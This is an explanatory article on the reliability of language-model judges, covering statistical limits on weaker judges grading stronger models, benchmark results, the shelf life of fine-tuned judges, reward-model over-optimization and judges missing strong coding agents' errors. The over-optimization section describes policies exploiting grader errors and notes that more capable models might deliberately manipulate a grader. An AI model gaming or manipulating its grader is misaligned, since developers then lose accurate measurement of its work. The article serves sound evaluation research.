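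High agreement with human labels therefore gives little assurance that a judge scores models accurately. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate or underrate a model by up to 15 percentage points. Unless we know more about the judge's errors, we can be sure it ranks two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, and the best models often differ by only a few.

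That is a worst case, and judges often do better in practice. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three small judges, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, grade three larger or newer models on 615 questions. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, and the relative sizes of the gaps between the models' scores were almost identical. This suggests that the choice of judge mattered little there, and that no judge moved its own company's model up the ranking. But judges that share errors can agree on a wrong ranking, and three graded models are too few to generalize from.

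### How many human labels can a judge save?

If a judge's errors depend on the graded model, an obvious remedy is to collect some trusted labels on the new model's outputs and use them to correct its score. Suppose people label a few hundred outputs and the judge grades many thousands. The corrected score is the judge's average on the large set plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the small set. If the judge overrates the model by six points, the correction will subtract six points on average. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

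The correction works for any judge, but its precision depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the two across outputs. Even with unlimited verdicts, adding the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this if it uses only labels and verdicts, without modelling how they depend on the question. They then show that ρ² is at most one half, so that the judge can at best double the value of the labels, under two conditions:

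- The judge agrees with the labels on at least half of the outputs.
- Its rate of agreement is no higher than the share of outputs that are correct.

The second condition represents the idea that the judge is no better than the graded model. For questions with two options, the judge's rate of agreement equals its accuracy.

A program that accepts every output agrees with the labels whenever the model is right. The judge differs from this program only on the outputs the judge rejects. So if the judge agrees with the labels no more often than the program does, at least half of the outputs the judge rejects must be correct. At least half of those it accepts must be correct too, or its overall agreement would be below 50%. The probability *p* that the output is correct is therefore at least one half, whichever verdict the judge gives.

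If the model's answer is correct with probability p given the judge's verdict, the remaining variance is p(1 − p). This is at least (1 − p)/2 because p is at least one half. Averaged over all verdicts, the remaining variance is at least (1 − b)/2, where *b* is the model's overall accuracy. Without the judge, the variance is b(1 − b), so at least 1/(2b) of it remains, which is always at least half. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels.

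In the worked example, the judge rejects 14 of the 90% model's answers, and 10 of those are correct. The formula gives a factor of 1.07, so 1,000 human labels with the judge's help are worth about 1,070 without it. For the 60% model, the factor is 2.4. The twofold limit does not apply to that model because the judge agrees with the labels much more often than the model is right.

The savings in Dorner and colleagues' experiments were also modest. On MMLU, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between two chatbot responses, the factor was below two for all six models. Using the probability a judge assigned to each answer, rather than just its chosen answer, raised the factor somewhat, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

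According to the theorem, people who use a weaker judge must still label many of the new model's outputs to measure its accuracy precisely. Dorner and colleagues note that this limit may not hold if grading is much easier than the task, or if there is enough data to train a specialized judge.

### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test whether judges can tell correct responses from wrong ones on hard questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions on which it gave both correct and wrong answers. From these they made 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong response, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because both responses came from the same model, they had few differences in style, and a judge could not favour the one from its own model family, as LLM judges tend to do.

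Each judge saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to answer the question first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and the best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, scored 80.9%. A judge that chose at random each time would be right on both showings only 25% of the time, although Tan and colleagues compare these scores with 50% for guessing.

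Those scores are now out of date. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct label on 96.4% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%. The scoring was more lenient because it used a single verdict per pair and excluded ties. GPT-4o scored 66.7% under the same method. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) averaged results over both orders of each pair. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%.

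This is a large improvement even allowing for the differences in scoring, but GPT-4o wrote all of the responses. The new scores show that judges from 2026 can grade a much weaker model from 2024, but not whether they can grade the best models of 2026. The pairs have also been public for some time, so newer models may have been trained on them.

Tan and colleagues also tested a stronger graded model, building 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. All five judges they tested were less accurate on these than on the pairs built from GPT-4o's responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell the most, from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. This is consistent with stronger models being harder to grade, but the two sets also used different questions. The method selects questions that the graded model answers inconsistently, and these are likely to be harder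 when that model is stronger. Knowledge questions, which were among the hardest for most judges, also made up 57% of the new set, compared with 44% of the original.

### Is checking easier than solving?

People who expect weaker judges to grade stronger models accurately often argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorization is far easier than finding the factors. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to recognize correct answers without becoming able to produce them. Its example is the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network exactly once.

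But this isn't true of every task. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that generating an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, while checking one may not. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures, because they only need different numbers of connections, but it can be much harder to tell whether two given networks have the same structure.

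For JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues also asked four of the judges to solve the questions themselves, so judging can be compared with solving. Overall, the models judged about as well as they solved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Judging was easier than solving in mathematics, where GPT-4o solved 59% and judged 75% correctly, but harder in coding, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% and judged 64% correctly. The percentages aren't equivalent, since a judge has only two responses to choose from, but they give little support to the idea that checking is generally easier than solving.

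Evidence from newer models also suggests that judges do better when they reason before answering. Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, which scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it answered at once and 84.0% when it reasoned first, although the second test showed each pair of answers in only one order. "Decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing out their reasoning, scored between 66.6% and 84.6%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the best open decision models reached 82.6%, below the strongest reasoning judges.

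*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Three leading models wrote step-by-step solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. Human experts provided the reference labels. The share of steps that a model checked correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. The two shares would be equal for a checker that accepted every step, so the models did better than that. In Dorner and colleagues' terms, agreement was higher than the graded model's accuracy, so the twofold limit would not apply if the same were true of whole solutions. But the rate of agreement doesn't measure how many of the wrong steps the models missed.

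The most direct test of how the graded model's strength affects judging is *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both solvers and judges, on more than 4,000 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judges had no answer key. For each question and solver, the researchers gave the judges eight responses, half correct where possible, and measured sensitivity and specificity separately.

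As the graded models got stronger, the judges' sensitivity rose slightly, but their specificity fell substantially, meaning they missed a larger share of the models' errors. Harder questions lowered sensitivity, so judges rejected more correct answers to them, but had no consistent effect on specificity, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the fall in specificity. This is some of the best evidence that strong models' errors are themselves harder to catch, though all of the models are now old and most were small.

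A judge's own ability also mattered, but how much depended on the difficulty of the question. On questions of medium difficulty, judges that were better at solving the questions were also better at judging answers. On easy questions extra ability made little difference, and on the hardest questions it helped only above a certain level. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may therefore do little to improve grading on the hardest questions unless the new judge is much stronger.

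A judge catches more of a weak model's errors, so using a judge to filter answers helps weak models more than strong ones. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, the accuracy gap between them shrank by about three quarters.

A cheaper judge is sometimes good enough. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap judges were not measurably worse than leading models at matching human pass or fail marks on 200 proofs. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The leading models also followed the human scores more closely when grading on a scale.

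### Reference answers and rubrics

Giving the judge a correct answer should help most, since it then only has to compare two answers. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question and gave these answers to 14 decision models. Eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it judged with reasoning. The weakest, a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 66.6% without the reference answers to 88.0% with them.

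A weak judge can therefore grade a much stronger model if it is given reference answers from another source. In this test, those answers came from GPT-5.6, which is much stronger than GPT-4o, the model that wrote the graded responses. If the graded model is the strongest available and another model writes the reference, correct answers that the reference model missed will count as wrong, which is the problem Kim and colleagues found. An answer key written by experts avoids this, but one may not exist for new or very difficult questions.

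References also suit some tasks better than others. On RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses and the prompts are more varied, the reference raised the weakest decision model's score from 57.3% to 68.5% but lowered the strongest's from 87.0% to 81.8%, possibly because a single short answer is a poor guide when several responses could be good. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found a similar problem on short factual questions, where judges that relied only on references gave low scores to correct answers missing from the references.

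Judges don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct reference with a false one and checked whether judges graded according to it. Many relied instead on what they had learned in training, even when the prompt was designed to prevent this. A judge could also reject a strong model's correct answer that matches the answer key, if the judge learned something different in training.

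*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found almost the opposite. When judges marking students' physics answers were given a false solution, they followed it and their marks became much less accurate. The ranking of the answers was less affected. Gemini's rank correlation with human markers was 0.74 with the false solution and 0.85 with no solution. The two studies may differ because judges reliably recall simple facts but not long calculations, although neither study tested this.

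Rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, are an alternative when there is no single correct answer. The judge must still decide how heavily to penalize each mistake. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared LLM judges with experts who marked students' mathematics against a rubric. The experts consistently required each step in the rubric, while the judges were lenient if the solution looked plausible or reached the right result. In two of the cases the researchers examined, the judge correctly identified the student's main error but still gave too many marks.

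## Do judges trained on older models' outputs fail on newer ones?

Developers often fine-tune a judge, which means training a language model further on examples of grading. This can make a small model judge as well as a much larger one. But the answers in those examples come from models that existed at the time, so the judge may learn to spot those models' mistakes and miss the mistakes of later ones. This could happen even if the judge can solve every question itself.

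In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on the outputs of weak models and tested them on the outputs of strong ones.

### How the study worked

The main experiments used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each problem from each of nine open models. Four weak models answered correctly 17–26% of the time, and five strong ones 42–50%. The strong models were mostly newer, but all nine came out between June 2024 and March 2025, and one weak model was newer than two of the strong ones. The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of model strength than about the effect of model age.

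The judges compared pairs of answers from the same model, one correct and one wrong. The pairs from the weak and strong models covered the same problems. JudgeBench lacked this control when Tan and colleagues compared pairs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Singh and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, as judges. Each was trained on 70,000 pairs, either all weak or all strong, and never on its own outputs. GPT-4o supplied several explanations and verdicts for each pair. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the explanations that led to correct verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour those over explanations that led to wrong verdicts. A third method combines SFT and DPO.

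The measure was consistent accuracy, which, as on JudgeBench, requires the right choice in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

### Four measures of shelf life

The researchers defined four differences in accuracy. In the table, an "old judge" was trained on weak models' outputs and a "new judge" on strong models' outputs. The ranges are in percentage points and cover problems that were not in the training data.

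| Measure | Definition | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FutureProof | Old judge on strong pairs, minus old judge on weak pairs | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | New judge on strong pairs, minus old judge on strong pairs | 0.3 to 7.6 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | New judge on weak pairs, minus old judge on weak pairs | −3.3 to 2.1 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| CompatibilityShift | New judge on weak pairs, minus new judge on strong pairs | −3.4 to 1.9 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

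For example, Mistral-24B trained on weak outputs with the combined recipe scored 71.4% on weak pairs and 65.2% on strong ones, a FutureProof of −6.2. When trained on strong outputs, the same model scored 71.1% on strong pairs, which is 5.9 points higher (its RefreshAdvantage).

FutureProof was negative in all nine mathematics settings (three base models with three recipes each). It was also negative in all six settings on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. The researchers trained only the two Mistral judges on MMLU-Pro. Each MMLU-Pro drop is too small to mean much on its own, because with 2,500 pairs in each test set, the difference between two sets has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

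RefreshAdvantage was positive in every setting. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, where accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.9%. The paper's text attributes this 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but its accuracy table shows a gain of 4.4 points there. SFT alone raised accuracy by at most 2 points.

### Harder pairs or outdated training?

A negative FutureProof score does not prove that the judge's training is out of date. Strong models' wrong answers may be more convincing, which would make any judge less accurate on them.

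Two other measures help test whether strong pairs are simply harder to judge. RefreshAdvantage compares two judges on the same strong pairs, so difficulty is equal for both, and the new judge still does better. CompatibilityShift compares new judges' results on weak and strong pairs. If strong pairs were harder and training made no difference, new judges would do better on weak pairs than on strong ones. They did worse on weak pairs in eight of the nine mathematics settings and all six MMLU-Pro settings. So judges do best on the kind of output they were trained on.

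But Singh and colleagues also tested the base models before training them as judges, and those results change how FutureProof should be interpreted. Here are the average accuracies on mathematics, calculated from their table.

| | Weak pairs | Strong pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weak outputs | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on strong outputs | 53.4% | 55.0% |

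The untrained models scored 3.5 points lower on strong pairs, almost the same as the 3.6-point drop for judges trained on weak outputs, so most of the FutureProof drop probably existed before training. Training on weak outputs raised accuracy by about 19 points on both kinds of pair, so what the judges learned from the old models carried over almost completely to the new ones. Judges with outdated training did miss a gain of about 4 points, the average RefreshAdvantage.

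Untrained judges often reverse their verdict when the order of the answers changes, which consistent accuracy counts as an error. Some of the 19 points may come from reducing these reversals, which would help equally on any pair, so the ability to recognize mistakes could have carried over less well than the averages suggest.

Judges trained on weak models' outputs did not do as well on strong models as they could have, but they still did far better than untrained judges, so "fail" is too strong a word. The gap between the weak and strong models was also modest by current standards, and a larger gap might hurt the judges' performance more.

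### Updating an old judge

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training. They gave the judges trained with DPO on weak outputs one further pass through the strong training data. This is how accurate the judges were on strong pairs from new mathematics problems.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge, updated | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
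| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The update recovered about half of the available gain for Llama, none for Ministral and a sixth for Mistral-24B. Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears, but the accuracies they report don't support this. The small differences they plot as retraining's remaining advantage are the updated judge's gains over the old one.

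The comparison is somewhat unfair to continual training, because the new judges made three passes through the strong data. The extra training improved the updated judges by 2.5 to 3.3 points on strong pairs from problems they had already seen, but less of what they learned carried over to new problems.

### New questions are a separate problem

The researchers also measured how well judges perform on unfamiliar questions. They tested each judge on fresh answers to problems from its training data and on fresh answers to other problems from the same source. The same group of models wrote both sets of answers.

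In mathematics, the trained judges were less accurate on the new problems in 17 of 18 settings, by 4.9 points on average. The largest drop, from 81.3% to 71.1%, was for Mistral-24B trained on strong outputs with the combined recipe. This time difficulty can't be the main explanation, since the untrained models' accuracy on the two sets of problems differed by less than 2 points. The trained judges had probably memorized something about the problems they were trained on, such as the answers.

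The two effects can combine. A Mistral-24B judge trained on weak models' outputs with the combined recipe scored 76.9% on weak models' new answers to familiar problems, but 65.2% on strong models' answers to unfamiliar ones. Testing it only on the first kind of answer would overstate its accuracy on the second by almost 12 points.

### When the graded model trains against the grader

The graded models discussed so far had no connection with the judge, but developers also use graders to train the models they grade. A *reward model* is a language model trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. It scores each response, and reinforcement learning then makes the graded model (called the policy in this research) more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model therefore has to grade outputs that are less and less like those it learned from.

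In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

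At first, the score from the large reward model rose along with the score from the small one. With further optimization, the small model's score kept rising but the large model's score fell. This is *over-optimization*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they started, the large model's score under best-of-n followed

R = d(α − βd)

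where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance all of the improvement is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization.

Lucky errors, like those that inflate a translation system's score when developers tune it on a metric, cannot by themselves explain the fall in true quality, because in the simplest case they only slow its rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, a differential error that the training itself creates.

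The researchers also compared two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one improved less, but the gap between its two scores was almost the same as the smaller one's, and the large reward model's score peaked at almost the same distance. In this experiment, the stronger policy did not exploit the grader more. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that more capable models might deliberately manipulate a grader, which these policies could not do.

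Collecting fresh labels during training should help. Suppose a developer splits the optimization into *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model at the start of each. For reinforcement learning, where the fitted formula is d(α − β log d), each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total over k stages is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

so retraining adds βd log k to the final score. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances simply add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested.

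### Reward models on newer policies

More labels on older models' outputs seem to be a poor substitute for labels on newer models' outputs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to compare responses, and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The best improvement a smaller model could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the growth followed that formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the improvement by about 40%, and doubling the number again would add less than 3%. The study chose among responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so it did not test whether labels on a newer policy's outputs would do better.

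*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimization as the same kind of mismatch that Singh and colleagues studied. It shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is statistically inconsistent for the updated policy, meaning that even unlimited data from the starting policy would not give the right parameters. It proposes retraining the reward model periodically, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs. This improved results on summarization and chatbot training, although weighting cannot add examples of behaviour that the starting policy never showed.

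*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system that does collect new examples. One model writes mathematical proofs and a second, the verifier, grades them. As the first model improves, it writes proofs with faults that the verifier may miss in a single attempt, and these proofs become training data for the verifier. Labelling by hand gets slower as errors become subtler, so the verifier analyses each proof many times, and a further check tests whether the problems it reports are real. If none are, the proof is labelled correct. This saves human labour, but if the verifier misses an error every time, the faulty proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

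*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a counterexample. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, using a judge's estimated probability that each answer was correct as the reward. They then compared the rewards with an answer key for all 25,600 answers from a training run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout the run's 100 steps, with no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge. This shows that a grader's errors don't always grow as soon as the model being trained changes. But a small model may not change much in 100 steps, so the result doesn't show that the judge would remain reliable in longer training.

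A developer without an answer key can still look for warning signs. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking how often the grader rejects outputs, how much different graders disagree, and which outputs score highly but do badly on independent checks.

### Judges that were only prompted

Singh and colleagues also tested untrained base models, which only followed a grading prompt, as many LLM judges do. These models were also less accurate on pairs of strong models' outputs, by 2.7 to 4.7 points in mathematics and about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. They were small models, and the strongest judges of 2026 may behave differently.

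The benefit of retraining does not apply directly to prompted judges, because they have no training set of graded examples to replace. But their users may have chosen the prompt's wording, its sample verdicts or the pass mark by testing them on older models' outputs. Those choices could also go out of date, although Singh and colleagues did not test this.

Over-optimization probably does carry over, because it requires only that the grader makes errors and that someone optimizes against its scores. So a developer who repeatedly revises a model and keeps the version a prompted judge rates highest is running a slow form of best-of-n.

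## Does a fixed judge err differently on successive versions of an agent?

Software teams often use an LLM judge to decide whether a new version of an AI agent is better than the current one. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or talking to a customer. Comparing the versions' scores is fair only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on both.

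Li (2026) tested this assumption in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. The judges only followed a prompt, so any change in their accuracy could not have come from the outdated training that Singh and colleagues studied.

### How the study worked

The main dataset comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent submits a patch (a change to the code), and the benchmark runs the project's tests to see whether the patch resolves the issue. Li used the test results as reference labels. Li took 250 of the issues and the public patches from 35 agents, which resolved between 20.0% and 77.6% of those issues. All the agents used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

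Before collecting the verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions from the same product lines, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In 12 pairs, the upgrade was a new model. In the other eight, it was a new scaffold version, more reasoning effort, a variant of the same model, or a combination of these.

The judges read each issue and its patch, then decided whether the patch resolved it. They could not run the code or see the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol graded almost all of the 8,750 patches. An outage stopped a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, before it finished grading, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

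Li also used two smaller datasets. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop, and the benchmark checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Li had four judges grade GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 155 of these tasks, with four attempts at each. AgentRewardBench contains attempts by four web-browsing agents, with labels from human experts and verdicts from 15 automated graders. Li reanalysed 1,106 of the attempts.

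### Marginal and task-conditioned error

A judge's *marginal* error rates, meaning its error rates over all of an agent's outputs, can differ between two agents even if the judge treats both identically on every task. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong patches for simple issues and 60% for complicated ones, whichever agent wrote them. If half of an old agent's failures are on complicated issues, the judge's false acceptance rate for that agent is 40%. If 90% of a new agent's failures are on complicated issues, the rate is 56%, only because the new agent fails on a different mix of tasks.

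*Task-conditioned* differential error means that the judge's error rate depends on the agent even among outputs for the same task with the same reference label. It may not show up in the marginal rates, because a judge could be too generous to an agent on some tasks and too harsh on others.

To test for task-conditioned error, Li grouped the verdicts by issue and by whether the patch passed the tests, then shuffled them among the agents within each group. If a judge treats all agents alike, the real verdicts should look like the shuffled ones. For all three judges, acceptance rates varied more between agents in the real verdicts than in any of 9,999 shuffles.

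### Attenuation and the differential component

Li's first proposition shows how changing error rates affect a comparison between two versions. It starts from the formula for the reported pass rate *y* when a share *x* of the outputs is correct. If *a* is the false acceptance rate, the old and new versions have reported pass rates of

y_old = a_old + J_old × x_old

y_new = a_new + J_new × x_new

Let Δs and Δa be the changes in sensitivity and false acceptance from the old version to the new one. J is sensitivity minus the false acceptance rate, so J_new = J_old + Δs − Δa. Putting this into the second equation and subtracting the first gives

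y_new − y_old = J_old × D + δ

where D = x_new − x_old is the true difference and

δ = Δs × x_new + Δa × (1 − x_new)

The comparison error is the reported difference minus the true one:

error = δ − (1 − J_old) × D

The first term, δ, is the *differential component*, the number of points the new version gains or loses because the judge's error rates have changed. It can reverse a comparison if it has the opposite sign from D and is larger in magnitude than J_old × D. The second term is *attenuation*, the shrinking of differences that Collot and colleagues described. Attenuation alone cannot make the worse version look better as long as J_old is positive.

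In the invented example with blatant and subtle errors, both models were right 60% of the time, so D was zero. Sensitivity was the same for both and false acceptance rose by 0.33, so δ = 0.33 × 0.4 ≈ 0.13, the 13-point gap in that table. In general, the closer two versions are in quality, the more of the comparison error comes from δ, and successive versions of an agent are often close.

### Results for the version pairs

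Li tested three judges on 20 version pairs, and the differential component was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%). Li calculated this component with a J based on both versions together, not just the old one. The component was detectable in only about 1% of comparisons for simulated judges that found some issues harder than others but treated all agents alike.

On average, the differential component added 6.8 points to the newer version's lead. The newer versions were in fact better by about 6 points on average, but attenuation reduced the measured lead by about 4 points, leaving an average comparison error of 2.8 points. This offset is partly luck, because it disappears when the new version is no better than the old one, which is when a developer most needs an accurate comparison.

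In one pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 configurations, the newer one used high reasoning effort and an updated scaffold, but its resolve rate was 0.4 points lower than the older one's. GPT-5 mini still scored it 8.0 points higher, and GPT-6 Sol scored it 9.6 points higher. Both of these increases were statistically significant.

Ignoring direction, the comparison error averaged 3.8 points and reached 11.6. Half of the true differences were smaller than 5 points.

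Li then counted how often a developer would decide differently using a judge instead of the tests, if the developer declared a winner only when a 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The decisions differed in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of these, the developer would have declared an improvement with the judge but not with the tests, and in the other three, with the tests but not with the judge. In six of the eight, the newer version did resolve more issues, though not by enough to rule out chance on 250 issues, so the judge was not necessarily wrong. None of the 20 upgrades made an agent significantly worse, so the study could not show whether a judge would have approved a harmful one.

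The total of 11 disagreements is also not evidence that the judge errs differently across agents. The simulated judges that treated all agents alike disagreed with the tests even more often, in about a third of comparisons, because attenuation turns real improvements into inconclusive results.

The judges did much better at ranking all 35 agents. Kendall's tau was between 0.71 and 0.79, which means they ordered roughly 86–90% of the pairs of agents correctly. As with translation metrics, a good overall ranking is little help in choosing between two similar systems.

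### Judges accept more of strong agents' failures

The judges often accepted wrong patches. The median false acceptance rate across agents was 66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini and 40% for GPT-6 Sol. The rates varied widely between agents, ranging from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol.

Li tested whether this variation followed the agents' strength by comparing how often each judge accepted an agent's failed patches with how often it accepted other agents' failed patches for the same issues. Li did the same for correct patches and subtracted one result from the other to get a task-conditioned version of J. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each of these measures and the share of issues each agent resolved. The last two columns come from a follow-up with a different scaffold, OpenHands.

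| Judge | False acceptance, 35 agents | J, 35 agents | False acceptance, 8 OpenHands agents | J, 8 OpenHands agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.827 | −0.783 | 0.905 | −0.976 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.764 | −0.718 | 0.976 | −0.952 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.865 | −0.741 | 0.952 | −0.881 |
| Mean | 0.819 | −0.747 | 0.944 | −0.937 |

Task-conditioned false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the 35 agents than for the weaker half. Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this rise was smaller, so J fell. Zhou and colleagues found the same rise in sensitivity and fall in specificity when older models graded answers to mathematics and knowledge questions.

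The judge GPT-6 Sol is newer than any model in the 20 version pairs. It accepted fewer wrong patches than the other judges, but its false acceptance still correlated just as strongly with the agents' strength.

Li ran a follow-up with the same 250 issues, judges and prompt on eight public OpenHands submissions. The correlations were even stronger, but eight agents are few, the submissions differed in their models, dates and computing budgets, and Li planned the test after seeing the first results. The follow-up shows that the trend is not limited to mini-SWE-agent, but not that it holds on other tasks.

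The OpenHands data also help separate strength from newness. Two submissions from May and August 2025, based on Devstral Small and a small Qwen model, resolved fewer issues than one from October 2024 based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all eight submissions, the rank correlation between date and issues resolved is only about 0.44. So at least in this small group, false acceptance could not have followed the agent's date as closely as it followed its strength.

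### Could the tests be at fault?

The tests that supply the reference labels sometimes reject correct patches, and this alone could make the judge's error rate appear to change with agent strength. Suppose the tests reject 5% of correct patches for every agent. For an agent that passes 20% of the time, about 1% of the apparent failures are really correct. For an agent that passes 78% of the time, the figure is about 18%, because it produces many more correct patches that the tests can wrongly reject and far fewer real failures. A consistent judge would then seem to accept more of the stronger agent's failures.

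The effect is probably too small to explain Li's results. If a judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones, the 5% error in the tests would make its false acceptance rate about 8 points higher for the stronger of these two agents. Li found a gap of at least 21 points between the two halves of the group, which differ less in strength than these two agents do.

Li also had GPT-5.5 check a sample of the labels, giving it the maintainers' own fix and their tests but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Its verdict differed from the test result on 41 of the 175 failed patches (23%) that most judges had accepted. These differences were no more common for stronger agents (correlation −0.003), which is evidence against faulty tests as the main explanation. But GPT-5.5 is another language model and may make the same errors as the judges. Li prepared 489 patches for two human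 reviewers, but neither had labelled any when the paper came out.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper is a preprint by a single author. Li recorded the predictions in advance, but in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the order of events or rerun the analysis. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped substantially with the study's design, code, analysis and writing. The judges' task was unusually hard, since they had to predict test outcomes from the text of a patch. A judge that can run code might make different errors.

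### Two predictions that failed

Li predicted the trend with strength from AgentRewardBench before reading the verdicts on SWE-bench. Li also predicted that judges would accept more failures on tasks that other agents had solved. On AgentRewardBench, the 14 LLM judges accepted 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. A plausible explanation was that failures on solvable tasks are near misses, which look like successes.

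On SWE-bench the effect was large and in the opposite direction. The estimated false acceptance rate was lower on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none of them had, by 48 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. When Li adjusted for differences between agents and between software projects, the gaps were about half as large but still clear. Perhaps a wrong patch is easier to spot when the issue has a well-known or simple fix, though Li did not test this.

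The reversal affects error rates pooled across tasks because a strong agent's failures are mostly on tasks that other agents also fail. On SWE-bench, judges accept a larger share of wrong patches on those tasks, so the task mix further raises the false acceptance rate for strong agents. On AgentRewardBench, the task mix lowers that rate and partly hides its rise with agent strength.

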